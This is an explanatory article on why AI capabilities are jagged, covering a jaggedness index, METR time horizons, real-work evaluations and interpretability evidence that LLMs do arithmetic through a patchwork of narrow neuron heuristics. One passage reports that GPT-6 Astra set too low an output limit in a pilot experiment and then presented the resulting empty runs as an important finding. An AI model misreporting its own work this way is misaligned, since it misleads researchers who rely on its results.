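# Do patchworks of heuristics explain why AI capabilities are jagged and hard to predict?

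## What are a jagged capability profile and a heuristic patchwork?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, after training on a very large amount of writing. The strongest models now do expert work in mathematics, programming and science, yet they also get some questions wrong that almost any adult would get right. Researchers call this pattern jagged. One proposed explanation is that a model learns many narrow rules instead of general methods. Together the rules give the right answer in most cases, but a wrong one where too few of them apply. If that is correct, a high average score is weaker evidence than it seems about any particular ability, including the dangerous ones.

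GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows the contrast. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), by the AI company Elorian, presents a test of everyday visual understanding that includes a much easier question. The question shows a photograph of a library shelf with gaps between the bound law journals and asks whether two more books would fit. They would, but GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on each of three attempts that there was too little space.

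### Three effects to explain

A jagged capability profile is a pattern of strengths and weaknesses across tasks that differs markedly from the human pattern. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) count even an uneven model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses fall on the same tasks as people's. They propose an index to measure how much a model's pattern differs from the human one.

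By this definition, a model can be jagged without being worse than people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 elementary questions from Google DeepMind. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of them right on a single try, while the people who vetted the questions averaged 90.8%. But the models miss surprising questions, and they do so after getting near-identical ones right. The exam is a poor guide to how common such misses are, because it was built from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries.

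Models' weaknesses also change over time. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that the top model score for reading analogue clocks rose from 13.3% in September 2025 to 66.7% a year later, compared with 89.1% for people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the weaknesses of Claude Fable 5.2, a leading Anthropic model, no longer lay in simple errors. Mollick had it rebuild a notoriously hard 1941 literature course as a website. Cross-checks found no major mistakes, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. The model did not detect either problem.

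AI capabilities can be uneven even within a single field. After OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in August 2026, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would already have produced far more results. That inference was reasonable in August but is weaker now, because by late November Kelly and colleagues could cite computer-checked AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

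The next effect, failure off-distribution, is easiest to see in a model whose training is fully known. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, the game of sliding fifteen numbered tiles into order. A conventional program solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia wrote each board and its solution as a string of symbols, and the model learned to continue the strings. It then solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards, and on 2,996 out of 3,000 it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It could not have done this by memorizing solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Yet when Bhatia gave the model a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It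 gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

The training distribution is the range of examples a model learns from and how often each kind occurs. The test distribution is the equivalent for the questions it is given later. Only about one in three million randomly scrambled boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so Bhatia's model had almost certainly never seen a nearly finished board as the opening position, although every training solution passed through one just before its last move. An input is off-distribution if it differs from the training examples in a way that affects how the model computes its answer, and a person may not notice the difference.

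The remaining effect is the sudden jump in ability. When researchers plot a model's average prediction error against its size, its data or the computing power used to train it, the points tend to lie close to a smooth curve, and the curve fitted to them is called a scaling law. Researchers fit such curves to task scores too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an aggregate score combines results on many tasks or benchmarks into one number. Particular abilities do not always improve smoothly. An emergent ability appears abruptly as models grow or train longer, where smaller or earlier models show almost none. Morris and colleagues credit the idea to Wei and colleagues (2022), and note that Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) object that the abruptness is an artefact of how researchers score the answers.

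A recent candidate for emergence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The size of the step depends on the set-up, as the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the testing software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. A jump between products is also weaker evidence of emergence than a curve across many sizes of one model, because developers change many things besides size between releases.

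### From prompt to answer

Models work on tokens, the chunks of text that make up their vocabulary. Bhatia's puzzle model has seventeen tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and one that marks the puzzle as solved. Meta's Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so it completes "226 − 68 =" by producing the whole answer as one token.

To pick the next token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the logit. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as probable, and a lead of 5 makes it nearly 150 times as probable. Many small increases to the same token's logit can thus add up to a large increase in its probability.

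The model has a stack of layers between the tokens and the logits, with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for instance from "68" to the position where the answer will appear. Neurons respond to patterns in the information that reaches them. An active neuron adds its own fixed contribution to the running result, scaled by how active it is, which may raise some logits and lower others.

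Researchers find out which components a model uses for a task by interfering with them. In activation patching, they copy internal activity from one run of the model into another. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models do arithmetic, gives the example of a model working on "226 − 68 =" while one component receives the activity it had on "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable, that component helps produce the answer. In ablation, a cruder method, researchers switch a component off, or replace its activity with an average over many prompts, and see what the model then gets wrong. A circuit is the subset of components that researchers identify in this way as carrying out a task.

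### Three ways to add 94 and 64

A system can answer 94 + 64 by recalling that the sum is 158. A lookup table works this way, storing the answer to every sum in its data. For numbers from 0 to 999, a complete table needs a million entries. If the entry for 94 + 64 is missing, the entry for 94 + 63 doesn't help. A lookup table therefore fails on the sums missing from its data, regardless of how hard they are.

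A model can also reach the answer with heuristics, which are narrow learned rules that each respond to a particular input pattern and push the model toward certain answers. A heuristic patchwork is a mechanism that answers by adding up the effects of many heuristics, none of which solves the whole task. Suppose that 94 + 64 triggers three rules. One favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers that end in 8, and the third favours answers between 140 and 165. Each rule adds one point to every answer it favours.

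| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rules together produce the right answer, although no single rule picks it out. The same rules also work for many other sums, including sums that never occurred in training, which gives the patchwork an advantage over a lookup table. But the system can go wrong when a rule is missing. Without the rule for 140 to 165, the numbers 158, 168 and 178 tie, so the system still gets the last digit right and the size roughly right but may be off by ten or twenty. On 9,024 + 64, which a person would hardly find harder, it may have no range rule at all, and would then reliably get only the last digit right.

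A general algorithm is a single procedure that gives the correct answer for every input of a task, as long as the system carries out its steps correctly. Column addition is an example, and it works even on numbers nobody has added before. A system that uses it can still make mistakes in individual steps. If it gets each column right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will get a three-column sum right about 97% of the time and a fifty-column sum only about 60% of the time. Its errors should therefore become more frequent as the number of steps increases, whether or not the numbers are familiar.

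A single wrong answer seldom reveals which method produced it. A missing range rule or a dropped carry can each put a sum off by ten, and only the pattern of errors over many sums can distinguish them. The three methods can also overlap. A patchwork whose rules become narrow enough turns into a lookup table, and a model might use an exact procedure for the last digit and rough ranges for the rest.

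### Where the terms came from

Morris and colleagues trace the observation that AI capabilities are uneven to Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took machines relatively little computation compared with low-level perception. The term "jagged" came later, from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on management consultants. They described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI can do some tasks but not others that seem similarly difficult.

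The phrase "jagged intelligence" comes from Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, according to *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026). Karpathy posted it on social media in July 2024, with the example of a leading model that failed to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. A contributor to the American Dialect Society's mailing list thought the consultants paper had probably inspired the phrase (*Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*). Researchers usually call a heuristic patchwork a "bag of heuristics", a term that appears in the subtitle of the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues. The word "bag" fits because the order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

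### Four tests for the explanation

A patchwork would produce jagged behaviour, but other mechanisms could too. Bhatia's puzzle model fails on easy boards in the way we would expect if it used narrow rules. However, Bhatia did not examine the model's internals, and a sound procedure that always starts as if the board were scrambled would also fail on those boards. The patchwork explanation has to pass four tests.

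The patchwork must be present in the model, so researchers have to find the rules among the neurons and use patching or ablation to show that these rules produce the answers and are not just correlated with them.

A patchwork explanation must predict which inputs a model will fail on. Predicting failure on unfamiliar inputs isn't enough, because a lookup table fails on those too. In arithmetic, for example, someone who knows the model's heuristics should be able to name in advance the sums it will get wrong, and preferably the wrong answers it will give.

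Researchers need to test whether changing the patchwork changes the failures, because the rules might accompany the failures without causing them. If the rules do cause them, removing the rule for 140 to 165 should make the sums that depend on it go wrong while the others stay correct. Adding a missing rule should fix the sums that lacked it.

The patchwork explanation must also account for jaggedness better than some good rival explanations do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) derives jaggedness mathematically from thin coverage alone. It imagines a model that has the right answer at scattered points and makes the best possible guess in between. The points are like the pylons of a bridge, and the guesses are like planks laid between them. If the bridge has spans of 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the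 longer one, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves the proportions the same. This kind of unevenness therefore needs no heuristics and remains as models scale. Poor perception is another possible cause. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on their exam were in visual tasks, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did on text. A model that cannot make out the gaps on a bookshelf will misjudge the space whatever method it then uses.

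## How uneven are current AI models?

A 2023 experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed why unevenness matters in practice. As Morris and colleagues note, how difficult a task looked did not indicate whether AI could do it, so consultants could not use difficulty to decide when to trust a model. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the specific tasks are outdated. Whether current models show the same pattern, and how strongly, depends partly on how researchers measure it.

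### The jaggedness index

The index that Morris and colleagues propose starts by putting scores from different tests on a common scale. For each task *i*, they take the model's score xᵢ, subtract the average human score μᵢ and divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their average. The result is the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. Because models are vastly superhuman at some tasks, a single extreme value could swamp all the others. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the values at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3:

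z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped values over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

A model that is equally far above people on every task has a J of 0, and so does a model that is equally far below them. The largest possible J is C.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

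| | AIME 2025 score | z′ | ARC-AGI-1 score | z′ | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | | 64.2% (22.8%) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's value for mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and its value for the puzzles is −1.02. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model is in roughly the top 3% of competitors in mathematics and roughly the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. The mean of the two values is 0.49, and each is about 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is always half the gap between the two values. Gemini 3 Pro improved much more on the puzzles than in mathematics, which narrowed the gap and reduced J to 0.91.

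These figures depend heavily on which people the models are compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from competitors, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Few ordinary adults could solve many AIME problems, so if they were the baseline, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

J also depends on the tests' maximum scores. Full marks on AIME are only 2.50 standard deviations above the competitors' average, and full marks on the puzzles are 1.57 above the human average. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to full marks in mathematics and had far more room to improve on the puzzles, so almost any better model would have had a lower J. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of about 0.47, only because full marks are further above the human average on AIME than on the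 puzzles.

Adding more tasks makes the index less arbitrary but can hide a severe weakness. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above people on nineteen tasks and 3 below them on the twentieth. Its J is about 1.09, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the example, although its worst score is far lower. J is of little use to anyone who relies on the model for the twentieth task, because they need to see its score on every task.

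There is also no obvious list of tasks to use. Morris and colleagues consider ten to twenty broad cognitive abilities, catalogues of practical skills (one European catalogue has about 14,000) and records of what people use AI for. They chose AIME and ARC-AGI-1 only to illustrate the method, and they leave measuring real models to later research. The example is good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had one large gap and that its successor had a smaller one, but it doesn't establish how jagged either model was overall.

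### How long a task can models handle?

Task length gives a scale with a much higher upper limit. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and measured or estimated human completion times.

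METR assumes that success becomes less likely at a steady rate as tasks get longer. If *h* is the model's horizon and *t* the length of the task, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where β describes how strongly length affects the model. On METR's own software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed at 65% of 50-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

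In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, competition mathematics and science questions. In computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs and websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. If a model's horizon is 100 minutes in one domain and 2 minutes in another, the formula gives it a 50% chance of success on a 100-minute task in the first and about 3% in the second. The gap looks smaller in calendar time, because a factor of 50 is between five and six doublings, which would take nearly two years at four months each. METR found that computer use lagged by about that much.

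Some of the lag may have had little to do with reasoning. In OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, models work from images of the screen, and the OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models can read the underlying structure of a web page, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation. The OSWorld estimate is also rough, because METR had only overall scores and had to assume that β was the same as for software.

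In other cases, measures of human difficulty poorly predicted which tasks models would find harder. METR found that the price of a freelance programming job did not significantly predict whether o1, an OpenAI model, could do it. Video length also poorly predicted whether a model could answer questions about a video. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and still managed 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The video result is weak evidence of jaggedness, because people can skip through a long video and may not find it much harder either. The freelance result is closer to what Dell'Acqua and colleagues saw among consultants, since clients presumably pay more for work that is harder or takes longer for people.

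METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through May 2026, gives newer horizons mainly for software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR has not published newer ones for the other domains. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

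The same work also found unevenness within a single domain. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These lengths are close to GPT-5's horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the length at which it is expected to succeed about half the time. METR currently runs each task six times. A model with an even chance on every run would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64, so luck explains little of the split. Most of the variation came from differences between tasks other than how long they take people. The tasks may not have looked equally hard to people, however, because two jobs that each take an expert two hours can demand quite different skills.

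### Tests on real work

Benchmark tasks tend to be cheap to run and easy to score, and METR expects them to be easier for models than real work in the same field. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

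In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch's staff graded AI models' outputs against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements. Both did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues caution that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier ones.

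GPT-6 Astra, which scored 98% on research-level mathematics problems, made a surprisingly elementary mistake when it had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who saw so many empty runs would normally check the set-up first.

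In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their predecessors had roughly tied on Epoch's work tasks in October, so one model can quickly gain a lead on this kind of test.

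In a set of 11 tasks, like the October one, a 17-point gap could come from just two tasks on which one model met nearly all the requirements and the other almost none. A different choice of tasks might shrink the gap or reverse it. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law, biology and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. The same model thus came first on one test of professional work and well behind Fable 5.2 on another. Differences in grading may account for some of this, but the rank of a model with an uneven profile will also depend on which tasks a tester includes.

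The previous generation had a similar split within Epoch's own index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These differences between two strong models are small, and most of the unevenness that concerns users is between either model and a competent person.

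### Are the gaps closing or moving?

Several well-known weaknesses have shrunk. Computer use was the weak domain in METR's comparison, and Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that the best systems of the time scored a little over 40% on the original OSWorld, against about 73% for people. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new score suggests that the best models no longer fail at computer use most of the time, but it doesn't show that they have caught up with people, because OSWorld 2.0 is a different test.

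AI models have improved at paid freelance work, from a much lower base. The Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects, including architecture, animation and audio, and measures how often human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still fell short on most projects.

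The remaining gaps may also have changed in kind, as Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, argues from early use of Fable 5.2. Mollick calls the model "Jagged AGI", taking AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Asked for a business that would earn $20,000 a year, Fable 5.2 screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments, and then planned a newsletter to tell equipment sellers about coming park and water projects. Mollick would have been impressed to get such a plan from a team of MBA students.

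The faults Mollick found were in taste and judgement. For the literature course, which the poet W. H. Auden originally taught, Fable 5.2 gathered what Auden had written about the poems. Yet when Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it produced confident readings that ignored Auden's views. It could fix each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or an unclear request. Epoch's pilot experiment is stronger evidence of the same kind of gap, because a limit that stops 22% of runs from answering is a mistake regardless of taste.

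Results from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of messy office projects by the company Artificial Analysis, also fit Mollick's account. Weaker models fail at basic execution, and the types of error shift as models improve, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks. That low figure need not mean the model is uneven, because a model that meets each of 20 requirements 84% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A better sign of real gaps is that no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

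Mollick's claim that the weaknesses no longer lie in simple errors is too strong if it applies to all current models and all kinds of input. Three leading models made a very simple error when they misjudged the gaps on the library shelf. Simple errors seem to have become rare in text and code but are still fairly easy to find in images.

A model whose failures move to harder tasks may be getting less jagged, even if it still fails often, because jaggedness is a difference from the human pattern and people also fail more often on harder tasks. In the strategy video game Slay the Spire, for example, Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went within six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of those games but only 17% at the hardest setting, where top human players win about 85%. The model is clearly weaker than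 those players, but it struggles where a human learner would. Failing to question an experiment in which a fifth of the runs returned nothing is a sign of jaggedness, because a professional who could do the rest of the work would seldom make that mistake.

How uneven models look also depends on the scale. On a test with a maximum score, once the strong domain reaches the top, any improvement in the weak one narrows the gap. On METR's scale, computer use and software were improving at similar rates in 2025, so the ratio between their horizons stayed about the same. Self-driving was falling further behind. Using a different method, METR estimated that Tesla's system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, while software horizons were doubling about three times a year. At those rates, the ratio between the two grows about fivefold every year.

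The choice of tests can bias the picture in either direction. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If an evaluation keeps dropping the tasks that models can do, it will keep showing weaknesses however good models become. METR points out that researchers may build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress soon, which would bias results the other way. Nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that METR's nine benchmarks barely test.

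Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that it may be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it was still bad at. They also suggest that more varied training data might make capabilities more even, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for each correct result, might make them less even by improving only the skills that are easy to check. The October results at Epoch fit the second possibility, because the models were strongest in coding and data analysis and weakest where someone had to judge the quality of the work.

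## How does a model answer with many small rules at once?

Benchmark scores show where a model is weak, but researchers have to examine its internals to find out whether it produces answers by adding up many narrow rules. The best-documented case is simple arithmetic, which Nikankin and colleagues studied in four models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

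Each question had four tokens: two numbers from 0 to 300, an operator and an equals sign. The answer had to fit into one token, so the model had to produce it all at once, without writing out any steps.

### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues took 100 questions for each of the four basic operations, all of which the model answered correctly. They paired each one with a random question that had a different answer, such as "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =", and then patched one component at a time. Let *r* be the original answer (158) and *r′* the other one (38). If P is a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, the component's effect is

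E = ½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

Suppose a patch raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 80% to 40% (the percentages are invented). The first fraction is then 2 and the second is 1, so E is 1.5. A component that plays no part in the answer leaves both probabilities unchanged, so its effect is 0.

In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads had much effect. Three of them were used in all four operations, and each copied one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the final position, where the answer appears. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads in total, while multiplication needed 20. The neurons mattered more than the heads. Those in the first layer added details about each number, such as that it was above 100 or ended in 8. Neurons in the middle and late layers then worked at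 the final position, where the heads had brought the two numbers together.

To find out where the answer forms, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity. The probe could do this only at the final position and only from layer 16 onwards, about halfway through the model. Neurons in the middle and late layers therefore appear to produce the answer.

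Faithfulness measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit accounts for. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all arithmetic questions. They then divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token. Call this ratio NL(c) for the circuit, NL(M) for the whole model and NL(∅) when every component is at its average. Faithfulness is

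F = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL(M) is 1, because the whole model gets all of these questions right. If NL(∅) were 0.2 and NL(c) were 0.968, faithfulness would be 0.768 / 0.8 = 0.96.

The circuit in Llama3-8B has an average faithfulness of 0.96, with a low of 0.90 for multiplication. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance, but the circuit alone may not get 96% of the questions right. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, their ratio is still 0.95, but the model gives the wrong answer. Faithfulness measures how strongly a circuit supports the right answers, so it only roughly indicates how often the circuit answers correctly.

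The researchers then measured the effect of each neuron separately. In each middle and late layer, they kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their averages. Faithfulness stayed high. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, so the researchers treated the four operations as separate circuits. Each circuit has 3,200 neurons to explain, 200 in each of 16 layers.

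### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each of these neurons' activity for every pair of numbers. Many plots had clear bands or grids. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. After looking through the plots, the researchers defined five types of heuristic.

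| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Sums between 240 and 270 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a particular remainder | Differences divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | Sums with a 6 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | Subtractions such as 75 − 75, where it raises 0 |
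| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | Results of 4, 5 or 7 |

Some neurons respond to one of the two numbers but not to the result. One neuron in layer 16 is active when a number in an addition is small, yet the tokens it promotes most include 922 and 169, which have no obvious connection to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call such rules indirect heuristics and think they pass information to later neurons.

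A program then matched the neurons to rules. For each rule, it compared the *k* questions that fit the rule with the *k* questions on which a neuron was most active. For rules about the result, it also factored in how much the neuron raised the right answer. If the two lists overlapped by at least 60%, the neuron counted as following the rule, and it could follow several. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The researchers recognised no pattern in the rest.

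The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a broad rule can easily reach an overlap of 60%. Half of all questions have an even first number, so a neuron with random activity would overlap with that rule by about 50%. A match with a narrow rule is much stronger evidence. Only about 9% of the possible subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so random activity would overlap with that rule by about 9%. Each neuron also has many chances to match, since the program tries many ranges, remainders and digit patterns. People chose the categories, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a source of bias. The labels alone therefore don't establish that these rules produce the answers.

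### How 158 comes out ahead

A neuron can respond to a range of results even though no part of the model has worked out the exact result. If the first number is between 220 and 230 and the second is between 60 and 70, the difference must be between 150 and 170. Subtracting a number ending in 8 from a larger number ending in 6 gives a result ending in 8. Rules like these need only partial information about each number.

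The table below shows how such rules could produce an answer to "226 − 68 =". Nikankin and colleagues found rules of these types, but the amounts the rules add to each logit here are invented.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Even | Between 130 and 160 | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 12% |
| 156 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 7% |
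| 157 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5% |
| **158** | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | **5.0** | **55%** |
| 168 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 20% |

The probabilities assume that these five candidates are the only ones. 158 is the only candidate that all four rules favour, although each rule also favours at least one other and adds no more than 2 to 158's logit.

A small fault can produce a near miss. If the neuron for results between 130 and 160 fails to activate on this question, 158 and 168 tie at 4.0. If a neuron for results between 160 and 190 also activates slightly by mistake and adds 0.5 to 168, the model answers 168. Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers also suggests that the cause is weak support for the right answer, not a shortage of rules.

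In the real model, many more neurons take part and each can contribute less. If 20 neurons each raise the score for 158 by 0.25 more than the score for any other answer, 158 leads by 5.

### Switching the rules off

If the labels are right, switching off a rule should lower accuracy more on the questions it applies to than on others. Nikankin and colleagues tested each rule on 100 questions that fit it and 100 that didn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. When they set the activity of all the rule's neurons to zero, accuracy on the questions that fit fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the questions that didn't fit.

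The model thus still got about two thirds of the affected questions right. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons miss many of the questions that their rule should cover, so switching them off changes little on those questions. The model also uses several types of rule on each question, and the remaining ones can keep the right answer ahead. In the invented example, 158 still wins without the rule for even results, but it ties with 156 without the rule for results ending in 8.

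In another test, the researchers listed the rules that fit each question's numbers and answer, then switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. This happened in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The best evidence that the patchwork is present in these models is that the numbers in a question and its answer were enough to identify neurons the model depended on for that question. A lookup table would not behave like this, because each entry would serve only one sum, whereas these neurons serve many. But this result doesn't show that the rules are independent. If a model did column subtraction and had a separate group of neurons for each possible last digit, switching off the group for 8 would also spoil every question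 with an answer ending in 8. Researchers therefore need to know whether the rules belong to some larger procedure.

### How the rules build up during training

A patchwork might be a leftover from early training, or it might replace some earlier method. To check this, Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B that its developers had saved during training and published. They looked at a copy every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest copy with good arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000.

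The final set of rules formed gradually, and in each successive copy a larger share of the neurons already followed their final rules. Averaged over the copies, these neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. The other heuristics mattered less and later fell out of use. In every copy, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers therefore found no sign that the model had used another method earlier.

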